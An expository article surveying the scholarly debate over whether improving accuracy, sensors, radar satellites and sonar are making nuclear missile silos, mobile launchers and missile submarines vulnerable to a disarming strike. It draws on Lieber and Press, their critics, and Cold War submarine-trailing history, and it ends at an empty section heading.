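# The debate over Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's claim that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy

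## What Lieber and Press claim

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat depends on the nuclear weapons a state could still use after absorbing a nuclear attack, so strategists care less about the size of an arsenal than about these surviving weapons, called a second-strike force. Mutual assured destruction exists when two rivals can each devastate the other even after being struck first. Many scholars came to regard that condition as permanent between Washington and Moscow.

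Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College, both political scientists, have argued since 2006 that the survivability of nuclear forces is not permanent. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of a nuclear force outlasts an attack to retaliate, and they think that accurate weapons and better sensors are reducing it. They warn of counterforce, attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Its most ambitious form is the disarming strike, meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate. A state might also settle for damage limitation, reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do by destroying or intercepting them.

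States protect their weapons by hardening, concealment and redundancy. Hardening puts them in reinforced structures, such as underground missile silos. Concealment keeps the enemy from knowing where they are, and is what protects mobile launchers (vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles) and missile submarines (nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles). Redundancy means having many weapons, of several types and in many places.

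Hardening, concealment and redundancy each have weaknesses. Digging a silo is hard to hide, and a silo cannot move once the enemy has found it. Mobile launchers are easy to destroy if an attacker finds them. Concealment can also fail suddenly if the enemy works out how to find the hidden force, and the owner may not notice. Redundancy has declined because the world's nuclear stockpiles fell by about 80 percent after the Cold War.

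### The 2006 articles and the first replies

The argument began as a claim about American advantage. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning that it "could conceivably disarm" the long-range arsenals of Russia and China with a first strike. American weapons had steadily improved, Russia's had decayed, and China was modernizing very slowly. They also published a blunter version for general readers, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), in *Foreign Affairs*. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, quotes its statement that "Russia's leaders can no longer count on a survivable nuclear deterrent".

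Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, answered the same month. In *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he called primacy a "notoriously poorly defined and elusive goal" and stressed that the strike had to destroy every Russian launcher. His letter to the magazine, *Open to question* (2006), challenged the evidence that Russia's forces had decayed. By Lieber and Press's count, Russia had 39 percent fewer long-range bombers, 58 percent fewer land-based intercontinental missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the late Soviet Union. Podvig thought they were relying on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. Such counts measure lost redundancy but don't show whether the remaining weapons could survive an attack.

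The Pentagon also objected, but its argument was weaker. The magazine printed the letters together as *Nuclear Exchange* (2006). In his letter, Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, complained of so many errors that his department had to correct the record. According to Podvig's *Nuclear primacy again* (2006), Flory insisted that the United States does not deliberately give its weapons counterforce capability, while the strategist Keith Payne argued that Washington had never publicly accepted a preemptive first strike as a legitimate option. Podvig sided with Lieber and Press on this point because neither statement about intentions shows that the capability is missing. Wirtz, Lieber and Press continued the debate in *International Security* in 2007. Von Hippel considers an article by Bruce Blair and Chen Yali in *China Security* perhaps the most thorough rebuttal.

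Lieber and Press returned to the subject a decade later and wrote, in von Hippel's words, "more cautiously". They now described a trend toward vulnerability and no longer claimed an American capability. Von Hippel suspects they changed their position because Russia and China were both modernizing their arsenals, and Russia was keeping more of its submarines at sea and more of its mobile launchers in the field.

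### Accuracy

Most of the present dispute is about Lieber and Press's later argument, which they set out in full in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They begin with the missile silo. A warhead fired at a silo can hit (explode within the "lethal radius", close enough to destroy it), miss (explode too far away) or fail (malfunction on the way). The silo they use as a test case withstands a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch.

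Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable, or CEP, the distance from the aimpoint within which half of the warheads land. For a warhead that works, the standard formula for the chance of a hit is

$$1 - 0.5^{(R/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

where R is the lethal radius. The square matters, because it makes a modest gain in accuracy pay off heavily. Better guidance reportedly cut the CEP of the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, from 183 meters to 120. With a lethal radius of about 233 meters, which fits the published results, a working warhead's chance of a hit goes from 68 to 93 percent. Multiplying by the customary 80 percent reliability gives 54 and 74 percent, the figures in the article. Subtraction then gives the share of misses.

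| US warhead against a 3,000 psi silo | Hit | Miss | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, 1985 | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| Land-based missile, 2017 | 74% | 6% | 20% |
| Submarine missile, 1985 | 9% | 71% | 20% |
| Submarine missile, 2017 (high-yield W88 warhead) | 80% | near 0 | 20% |

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's policy brief for the Belfer Center, gives a modern submarine warhead about a 90 percent chance of destroying a missile silo. That is the figure one would expect from assuming 90 percent reliability, since a warhead that works would almost always destroy the silo.

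Fewer misses also reduce a problem that had long protected silos, which nuclear planners call fratricide, when one warhead's explosion destroys another warhead. Two warheads that arrive together can destroy each other, so planners must space them at least three to five seconds apart. But an explosion near the ground throws up debris, which forms a dust cloud six to eight seconds later and takes about twenty minutes to settle. A warhead flying into that cloud at full speed is unlikely to survive. Planners therefore had time for two shots, and if the first one missed, its dust shielded the silo from a third or fourth. A warhead that malfunctions generally raises no dust at the target. So once nearly every warhead either hits or malfunctions, a third shot is useful again, because if the silo has survived, there is usually no dust above it to stop the next warhead.

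In a strike on 200 silos, roughly Russia's number at the time, two 1985 land-based warheads per silo would leave about 42 standing, because each silo has a 46 percent chance of surviving each shot (0.46 × 0.46 × 200 ≈ 42). Two of the best modern submarine warheads per silo, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, would leave eight. The strike would still be a failure, because eight missiles could devastate the attacker's cities. At 90 percent reliability, which Lieber and Press think is closer to the truth for modern missiles, two silos would survive, and a third warhead per silo would bring the expected number below one.

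This multiplication treats each malfunction as independent, so a defect shared by a whole class of missile would make the result inaccurate. Lieber and Press call the results "simply the output of a model". The model leaves out the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the possibility that the victim launches on warning, firing its missiles before the incoming warheads land.

They add two improvements that raise the numbers further. The first is a "compensating" fuse, which the physicist Theodore Postol had analyzed. It uses an altimeter to detect whether the warhead is heading long or short, then adjusts the height of the explosion to bring it closer to the target. This makes the smaller W76 submarine warhead dangerous to silos. The United States had 768 W76s and 384 of the larger W88s in 2016, so the fuse roughly tripled the number of submarine warheads it could usefully aim at silos.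 The second improvement is rapid retargeting. If a missile fails early in flight, controllers can assign its target to a reserve missile within minutes. Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans make full use of this.

Accuracy also affects how many people a strike would kill. Fallout comes mostly from explosions low enough to suck soil into the fireball. A large weapon has to explode that low to destroy a silo, but a small enough one can explode higher, because as yield falls, the height needed to avoid fallout shrinks slightly faster than the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure. The largest weapon that can destroy a silo built to withstand 3,000 psi from above the fallout threshold is 0.35 kilotons. For a mobile-launcher shelter built to withstand 1,000 psi, it is 50 kilotons. A 0.3-kiloton bomb has to land very close to a hard target to destroy it, with a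 CEP of 10 to 15 meters. Lieber and Press judged that the B61-12, a guided American bomb then in development, would likely be that accurate.

Lieber and Press used Defense Department fallout software to simulate two attacks on five invented sites in North Korea. In the simulation, ten W88 warheads exploding at ground level killed millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs destroyed the same targets and, if the sites lay outside cities, caused deaths comparable to those of a conventional operation. The second attack depends on aircraft reaching their targets. By public accounts, no intercontinental missile had even the 50-meter accuracy that a 5-kiloton warhead would need, though Lieber and Press suggest that the compensating fuse might make up for the shortfall.

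Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald (2018), both at MIT, agreed that silos were vulnerable but denied that this mattered much. They were answering a short version of Lieber and Press's argument, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, in the newsletter *Physics and Society*. They wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a significant fraction of their weapons in silos, and that strategists had known about the vulnerability for decades. That is one reason states put weapons on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers.

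Lieber and Press replied that silos are not the only hardened targets. Many nuclear states keep their aircraft and mobile launchers in hardened shelters, store weapons in reinforced bunkers and run their forces from hardened command posts. This is a fair answer for an attack that comes while the launchers are still in their shelters. Once they have dispersed, an accurate warhead can still destroy a command post, but destroying a shelter no longer destroys the launcher.

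In the same reply, they cited in support a 1976 article in which John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin argued that Americans were exaggerating the danger to their land-based missiles. (The letter dates the article to 1980, but its footnote gives the correct year.) Steinbruner and Garwin also described the breakthroughs that would make the danger real, and Lieber and Press claim that all of them have since occurred. Their 2017 article names two of these, highly accurate missiles and rapid retargeting. Both concern missile fields, so the claim supports the argument about hardening much more than the argument about concealment.

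### Sensors

Lieber and Press make a more tentative case about forces that hide. They say that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge, and that intelligence about targets is the biggest obstacle to counterforce. But they argue that hiding is getting harder. Drones, undersea vehicles and sensors left on the ground now supplement satellites and piloted aircraft. Sensors pick up more kinds of signal, from radar echoes to the vapors leaking from a distant facility, and at finer resolution. Some can watch a road junction for months, whereas a spy plane once took a snapshot and left. Pictures that took days or weeks to reach an analyst in the early Cold War now arrive almost at once.

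No single sensor is decisive, so Lieber and Press's case depends on data fusion, which combines signals from different sensors to identify and follow one target, so that one sensor makes up for another's weakness. As evidence that submarines can also be tracked, they cite the American trailing of Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

Lieber and Press work through the example of a hunt for North Korea's mobile launchers. They assume the launchers sit in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some disperse in a conflict. They combine a digital map of the country's roads with terrain data and calculate which stretches of road each kind of sensor could see.

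Lieber and Press start with radar satellites, which can image the ground or detect moving vehicles at night and through cloud. They say each satellite can scan a strip 150 kilometers wide in enough detail to notice a moving truck. If the strip were centered on a missile base, a launcher would need at least two hours to drive out of it. A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometers to the side of the Korean peninsula sees on average 90 percent of the roads, and makes about two and a half such passes a day. With American satellites alone, the gap between passes is about 90 minutes, according to their shorter article. It could shrink to 24 minutes if the United States and its allies pooled their military radar satellites.

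Drones fill the gaps:

| Drones in the model | Share of roads covered |
|---|---|
| Four large radar drones circling 80 km outside the border | 54% |
| Four stealthy drones inside the country, each with five minutes to reach a view of the suspect vehicle | 84% |
| Both together | 97% |

These percentages measure how much of the road a sensor could see, not the chance of finding a launcher. The stealthy drones need another sensor to direct them, and keeping four on station would take at least twelve aircraft, before any losses to air defenses. The shorter article is less careful and claims that existing drones could watch the entire network "indefinitely". It is also hard to tell a launcher from an ordinary truck, although Lieber and Press suggest that once North Korea had used a nuclear weapon, any large vehicle near a missile base might draw a strike.

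Lieber and Press caution in a footnote against applying the example directly to Russia or China, which are larger and have different terrain, bigger arsenals and more modern defenses. They still believe that sensors are making both countries' arsenals more vulnerable, though more slowly. In *Article Review 88*, a largely favorable review, Jan Ludvik (2017) thought that because this caveat is in a footnote, readers could overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are.

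The hider will try to defeat the hunter's sensors with countermeasures such as decoys, jamming or disguise. Lieber and Press expect the hunter to keep the advantage, mainly because the states that hunt tend to be richer than the states that hide. The hider also has to defeat every sensor at once, and often escapes one by exposing itself to another. Launchers that avoid coastal roads, for instance, crowd into a smaller area inland. This reasoning fits North Korea much better than a wealthy rival, and Lieber and Press accept that countries with considerable resources can keep their forces survivable, at a cost.

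### The policy conclusions

Lieber and Press think their argument explains why the superpowers kept racing for better weapons and competing for allies, which had puzzled scholars because secure arsenals were supposed to make countries safe. That behavior was rational if a secure arsenal can become vulnerable later. Their argument also implies that states must keep improving their retaliatory forces just to deter as well as before, and should keep several kinds in case an enemy breakthrough makes one vulnerable.

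Lieber and Press are skeptical of arms reductions. They argue that a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons leaves fewer targets for a disarming strike, while the conventional missiles, missile defenses and submarine-hunting forces that could help carry one out keep growing. They warn in the policy brief that further cuts "could be destabilizing".

Lieber and Press are more ambivalent about whether the United States should seek better counterforce. It might deter a weaker enemy from starting a war or from using nuclear weapons in one, and it would limit the damage if deterrence failed. It might also set off arms races and harm crisis stability by increasing the pressure to strike first. In the 2017 article, they accept that both views may be right and that the balance depends on the case. But they doubt that restraint would achieve much, because modern conventional war requires the same sensors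 and precision weapons that threaten nuclear forces, and the United States will build them anyway.

Lieber and Press later seemed open to alternatives to ever more counterforce. In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), they considered how the United States should face Russia and China as nuclear rivals at the same time. They proposed that it reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting enemy civilians, as part of a broader rethink that might avoid the costs and risks of a new arms competition. Critics writing in *Proceedings November 2023* (2023), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, rejected the premise that aiming at weapons drives such a competition. They pointed out that Russia and China had begun expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization. They added that a small force aimed at cities would be more likely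 to weaken deterrence and would require a very expensive increase in conventional forces.

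## Engineering estimates of what sensors can find

In their North Korean example, Lieber and Press measure how much of a road network sensors could see. A disarming strike also requires the attacker to detect every launcher, tell it apart from other vehicles, and track it continuously until a weapon arrives.

If a country disperses 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others, an average of five will survive. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of finding them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of locating each one.

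These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that each launcher is found or missed independently. Suppose instead that the outcome depends only on whether the defender has a jammer that blinds the attacker's radar, and that there is a 5 percent chance it does. The attacker then finds all 100 launchers 95 percent of the time and none of them the other 5 percent. The average number of survivors is still five, but finding every launcher is much more likely than under independence, and so is finding none. A real hunt would fall somewhere between these two cases, because launchers share equipment and tactics but travel separately. The attacker would also have to guess how likely it is that the jammer exists.

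### Radar satellites

Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that these conditions occur together in about 30 percent of all hours over land. They also checked the weather in 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were visible at once in 64 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.7 percent. Cloud would give less protection to a small country whose bases share the same weather, because they would more often be clear at the same time, though darkness would still hide them all.

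Continuous tracking therefore needs radar, which works in two ways. Synthetic aperture radar produces images by using the satellite's motion to imitate a much larger antenna. Moving-target radar detects the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency caused by the target's motion. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite moves at about 7 kilometers per second and a truck's speed changes the echo only slightly. A parked truck produces no shift of its own.

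Fetter and Sankaran take their figures for large military radars from a 2007 study by the Congressional Budget Office. The last two costs below are the number of satellites multiplied by the study's rough price of $1 billion per additional satellite.

| Large radar satellites | Coverage of a given area | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1-meter images 20–40% of the time; fairly fast vehicles 40–67% of the time, at best | $33–46 billion to design and build, $33–49 billion to operate for 20 years |
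| 88 | 1-meter images 75% of the time | About $88 billion for the satellites |
| 300 | 0.1-meter images 75% of the time | About $300 billion for the satellites |

Even 75 percent coverage leaves gaps, and after each gap the attacker has to work out which of the vehicles now in view it had been following.

Small commercial satellites look like a way around the cost. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each. But they have less power and smaller antennas. The area a moving-target radar can search in a given time is proportional to its transmitting power multiplied by the area of its antenna. Fetter and Sankaran give this product as 4.1 kW m² for an ICEYE satellite and 400 kW m² for one of the large radars, so matching a large radar takes

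$$\frac{400}{4.1} \approx 98$$

small ones. Together they would cost $490–980 million, compared with about $1 billion for the large satellite. By this measure, searching has become cheaper by a factor of two at most.

The comparison leaves out some advantages of small satellites. Ninety-eight of them, spread around the globe, pass over a given place far more often than one does, and are harder to shoot down. They are also cheap to launch, at about $130,000 each, based on the $1,500 per kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran quote for a Falcon Heavy rocket. But a small antenna is worse at picking out slow vehicles, and adding satellites does not fix that. The comparison also ignores the cost of processing the data and how long each satellite can transmit on each orbit. Fetter and Sankaran do think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

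MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021), went further by modeling both the search for mobile launchers and the attack on them. He designed several constellations of radar satellites and used repeated random simulations to test how well they detected launchers. He then modeled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location and covered the possible locations with weapons. He tested this against the forces of an equal rival and a weaker one. Depending on the conditions, tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

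The attack would also require many warheads, because a launcher can keep moving during the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range ballistic missile takes to arrive. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying a launcher confined to one road would take between several and a dozen warheads, and at least several dozen if the launcher could use several roads or drive off them. At a dozen each, destroying 100 launchers would take 1,200 warheads, more than the United States had deployed on its submarine missiles in 2016. The attacker could instead send new coordinates to the missile in flight, but the United States has avoided this because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Current ballistic missile warheads also cannot maneuver after their release, about ten minutes into the flight.

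### Disguise and false alarms

MacDonald's case rests on countermeasures as well as cost. He found that several countermeasures to space-based radar were cheap or already available, so he thought radar satellites were unlikely to undermine the survivability of mobile launchers.

A jammer hides the radar's echoes in noise or sends it false ones. Decoys give the attacker extra targets to investigate. Fetter and Sankaran think that disguising the real launcher as something ordinary can work especially well. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to a common semi-truck and, when loaded, about as heavy as a commercial one. Hundreds of thousands of such trucks were on Soviet highways, and analysts could not have told the launcher from the others even in the sharpest satellite image.

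Large numbers of ordinary trucks make launchers hard to pick out, even when the launchers are imperfectly disguised. A recognition program might correctly flag 99 percent of launchers and wrongly flag only 1 percent of other trucks. In a country with 100 launchers and 200,000 other trucks, it would flag 99 launchers and 2,000 ordinary trucks.

Data fusion can help a lot. If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, counting only the objects that both sensors identify as launchers cuts the false alarms to about 20, but misses two launchers instead of one. However, a good disguise works against both sensors for the same reason, so their errors are no longer independent and the second sensor adds little.

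Machine learning has a related weakness. A neural network learns to recognize launchers from labeled examples, and in peacetime the attacker can collect examples only of what the defender chooses to show. Fetter and Sankaran point out that the defender may never exercise with all its countermeasures before a war. The attacker then cannot be confident that its software will work. It might adapt the software during a long conventional war, but it would probably not have time in the run-up to a nuclear one.

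Carr and MacDonald had made a more general version of this objection in their 2018 letter. They complained that Lieber and Press had listed only technological trends that favored the seekers, without comparing them with what hiders could do. For example, sensor networks might become more vulnerable to electronic warfare, and anti-satellite weapons would improve.

Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but replied that launcher crews have a much harder job than they did a few decades ago, when an enemy had few ways to watch a large deployment area deep inside a country. Crews now have to time their movements around radar satellites and anticipate every other way an enemy might find them. Lieber and Press still expected wealthy countries to cope better than poor ones.

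The estimates so far suggest that Russia and China could keep their launchers hidden, but North Korea has less money for decoys and probably fewer trucks to hide its launchers among. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable country could defeat persistent tracking with camouflage, concealment and deception, but they concede to Lieber and Press that it might not consider those measures sufficient without also building more nuclear weapons.

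### The effect of a lead in AI

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that most of these obstacles are matters of cost. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military hardware, cutting its cost to about a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar constellations, underwater drones and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices. At a tenth of the price, MacDonald's tracking system would cost tens of billions of dollars, which a superpower could easily afford.

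Pimpale's own figures make the tenfold saving look optimistic. In the accounts he uses from two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48 percent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21–22 percent. The remaining 31–51 percent is the cost of delivering the product, including materials, components and physical labor. If AI made everything except delivery free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and from suppliers. Pimpale argues that there is room for savings at suppliers, since a device that satellites use to orient themselves can sell for over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

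Cheaper satellites alone would not defeat disguise. In an earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale accepts that defenders can add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but he expects the leading country to find answers faster than its rival can invent new countermeasures. He estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into a usable capability. He also notes that physical experiments limit how far AI can speed up development.

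AI can also help a country hide its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* includes Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective. Fetter and Sankaran suggest, for example, that generative AI could produce large numbers of fake radio transmissions that are hard to distinguish from real ones. They think a defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. A country can also hide a missile in an ordinary-looking truck without having the world's best AI. So a lead in AI is a better answer to the objection about cost than to the one about disguise.

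Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack would avoid having to track mobile launchers on land. Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, so a surprise strike could treat them as fixed targets. The attacker would still have to stop the victim from launching on warning and find the missile submarines already at sea.

### Listening for submarines

The main way to find a submerged submarine is passive sonar, which uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of machinery and propellers and makes no sound itself. The system must classify each faint signal as a submarine or ocean noise. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a large search requires thousands or millions of these decisions every hour. Because submarines are rare and noise is everywhere, a system sensitive enough to catch every submarine would overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

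Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had never estimated the most important number, the maximum range at which an enemy could detect an American missile submarine. In their view, Lieber and Press had assumed that better listening and computing would help submarine hunters as they had in the Cold War, and had ignored physical limits. The actual noise level of the Ohio class, the current American missile submarine, is secret, but Snyder and Pelopidas cite an estimate from the 1980s of 90–110 decibels.

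That 20-decibel spread makes an enormous difference. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its level at a distance of r meters is

$$L(r) = L_0 - 20\log_{10} r$$

where L₀ is the level one meter from the source. A submarine that is 20 decibels louder can therefore be heard ten times as far away. The area that one listener can search grows with the square of the range, so it is a hundred times as large. If a listener could hear the quieter submarine at 1 kilometer, it could hear the louder one at 10. The ocean also bends, absorbs and reflects sound, so real ranges can differ greatly from this.

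Detection range also depends on the submarine's speed and the listening equipment. Stefanick reports Chinese calculations for the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometers wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. A large American listening array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometers and a fast one at 50 to 90. An array towed behind a ship would detect the slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometers.

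The journal printed Snyder and Pelopidas's letter with a response from Lieber and Press. Lieber and Press had already defended their view of submarines in 2018, when the physicist Alvin Saperstein wrote that no improvement in sensors consistent with known physics could prevent retaliation from the sea. They again pointed to the Cold War, when the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. They also argued that new American submarines would have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China developed over the next 30 to 40 years. They thought the problem was worse for Russian and Chinese submarines, because the United States leads in undersea warfare.

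This is a reasonable warning against complacency, but it does not give the missing detection range. The available evidence suggests that the range is shrinking. Stefanick writes that passive sonar seems to be losing range against all submarines, despite better signal processing. Ocean warming may be contributing. In simulations, *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming reduces acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

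### Why new sensors may protect submarines

Stefanick argues that new sensors will do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them. His argument starts with the mathematics of searching. A submarine can move into water that the hunter has already checked, so sweeping the whole area once does not guarantee finding it. In the simplest model, the chance of having found it after time t is

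$$1 - e^{-t/T}$$

where T is the time needed to sweep the area once. Reaching 95 percent takes about three times as long as a single sweep, and reaching 99 percent takes more than four times as long. This is for one submarine that isn't trying to evade. Against ten, with a 95 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is about 60 percent. The hunter must also keep following the ones it has found while it looks for the rest.

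Following a submarine is difficult because passive sonar gives the submarine's direction but not a reliable distance. The pursuer has to maneuver to estimate the distance, so it needs to be fast without becoming noisy. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the acoustic advantage it had over Soviet submarines. Underwater drones usually lack the endurance to follow a submarine. A group of drones could combine their bearings, but they would have to communicate, which could reveal their presence.

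The defender has an easier task, at least near home. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions, defended waters close to their coasts. They can lay sensors on the seabed there and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects the echoes. An intruder that used active sonar would reveal itself. The longer it searches, the more likely it is to run into the defender's sensors. If those sensors would take an average of ten days to find the intruder, and the intruder would take an average of 30 days to find the missile submarine, the defender has a 75 percent chance of detecting the intruder first. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer past friendly sensors.

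Decoys also make submarines harder to find and track. Russia's Surrogat, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometers, can imitate a submarine. The hunter loses time on each false contact, which can also disrupt the software that joins separate detections into a track. Stefanick notes that tracking software can fail above a certain density of false alarms, which depends on the system, even with unlimited computing power.

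American submarines rely much more on distance. They can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, and Stefanick expects that even the first step in finding them, searching that area, would be impractical for an enemy.

He considers only the United States, Russia and China, and mostly the next 20 years, so his analysis does not rule out Lieber and Press's worries about poorer countries and about submarines that must stay hidden for 40 years.

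### Looking for submarines from above

A submarine also disturbs the water around it, and some analysts hope to detect this from space. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine makes surface waves with an amplitude of 0.1 to 0.2 meters. A radar satellite might detect these with its most detailed imaging, but its operators would need to know where to look, because its resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a large area. A submarine at a depth of 100 meters and a speed of 5 knots would make no detectable surface waves.

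Pimpale proposes adding lidar, which measures the echoes of laser pulses. He says it could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 meters of the surface. Lidar needs clear weather, and Stefanick cites average cloud cover of 50 to nearly 80 percent over the Taiwan Strait. He estimates that each satellite would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second from a laser of about 2 kilowatts. Any other object 10 meters across would cause a false alarm, and a fairly weak light source on the surface could jam the sensor.

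Existing magnetic detectors can sense a submarine at about 1 kilometer, and some people claim that quantum versions could reach 6 kilometers. But a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so six times the range requires 216 times the sensitivity. Stefanick adds that decoys imitating the submarine's magnetic field could easily fool such a sensitive detector.

ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that missile submarines may find it impossible to avoid detection by the 2050s. Its contributors assessed existing and future sensors using software for reasoning with uncertain judgments. This method is useful for exploring possible futures, but its results depend on the quality of those judgments.

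Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the same debate and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. In an earlier presentation, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained that quantum sensors do not address the factors that currently limit detection, while satellites and lidar would need implausibly large advances. He found only one improvement promising, the use of AI to process passive sonar signals, and he expected the gains to be gradual. He based that judgment on unclassified research, which would not reveal a breakthrough a navy had kept secret.

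## The record of real hunts for missiles and submarines

Secrecy misled outside analysts during the Cold War. American intelligence officers questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and spy planes photographed the Soviet bomber bases. But in the 1950s, most strategists at the RAND Corporation, then the center of American research on nuclear war, believed that the United States did not know where the bases were. The RAND analyst Andrew Marshall knew about the intelligence work, and by 1960 he was calling the Soviet bombers "sitting ducks", since it took six to eight hours just to load them.

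Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that later analysts made the same mistake about submarines and mobile launchers. Lieber and Press cite Long and Green's history to support their claim that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Trailing means following a submarine closely without its crew noticing.

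### Soviet submarines

The first Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to enter the Atlantic to reach American targets. On the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy's seabed microphones could detect a submarine hundreds of miles away but could locate it only roughly. The Navy then sent a quiet attack submarine to find and follow it, sometimes for the whole patrol. Trailing was so common that American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times in 1970.

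In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could defend those waters, and they were too shallow for long-range listening. The US Navy responded with ships that towed sensitive microphones and with temporary listening networks it could lay quickly. Its submarines could also start following a Delta as it left port. The United States reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and learned a great deal about the tactics and timing of patrols.

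Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said that the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines, "do a body count and know exactly where they were". He said American attack submarines were following the Soviet ones at sea. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, judges that American dominance under the sea began to erode at the very end of the Cold War, and only modestly.

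The physicist Richard Garwin had thought it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. Jeremiah's account suggests that the US Navy came close. But Long and Green make a weaker claim than Lieber and Press do. They write only that many in the Navy felt able to target "a substantial portion" of the Soviet missile submarines. A disarming strike would also have required the Navy to sink every submarine it was following before any of them fired, while other forces destroyed the submarines in port and the missiles and bombers on land. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked.

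### Submarines today

Saperstein's objection concerned the missile submarines now at sea. Ludvik had already explained that Lieber and Press could not show these were vulnerable, because navies keep the current abilities of submarines and submarine hunters secret. Lieber and Press therefore had to use Cold War data, which show how vulnerable Soviet submarines were and how vulnerable submarines could be, but not how vulnerable they are now.

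Lieber and Press reply by pointing to the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years, which shifts their argument from the present to the future. The Cold War is an uncertain guide to that future because the countries hiding their weapons adapted too. Within about a decade, longer-range missiles made Soviet submarines much harder to follow.

Owen Coté, a historian of submarine warfare whose work both pairs of authors cite, gave a more specific answer in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* (2019). The blog Submarine Matters (2019) quotes his description of a newer American system of thousands of upward-facing listening devices on the deep seabed. Each device detects only what passes above it, in a zone about 20 miles wide at the surface. It is close enough to detect even the quietest submarine, but only briefly. A thousand devices with no overlap would cover about 314,000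 square miles, or roughly 0.2 percent of the world's ocean.

Such a system is useful mainly in narrow passages. Coté names the Luzon Strait and the Ryukyu Islands, the main exits from China's coastal seas to the Philippine Sea. How well submarines can hide therefore depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. A Chinese submarine bound for the open Pacific has to pass places where the United States and its allies can listen for it, while American missile submarines reach the ocean through friendly waters.

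Some Chinese officers share this view of their own navy. ASPI's *Undersea sensors* quotes a 2023 article in which Zhang Ning, of China's Naval University of Engineering, and his coauthors wrote that the chance of Chinese submarines being discovered when they leave port is "extremely high". The article covers Chinese submarines in general, and detecting a submarine as it leaves is easier than tracking it afterwards. Still, the Cold War record is a better guide to the risks facing Chinese submarines than to those facing American ones.

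### Soviet mobile missiles

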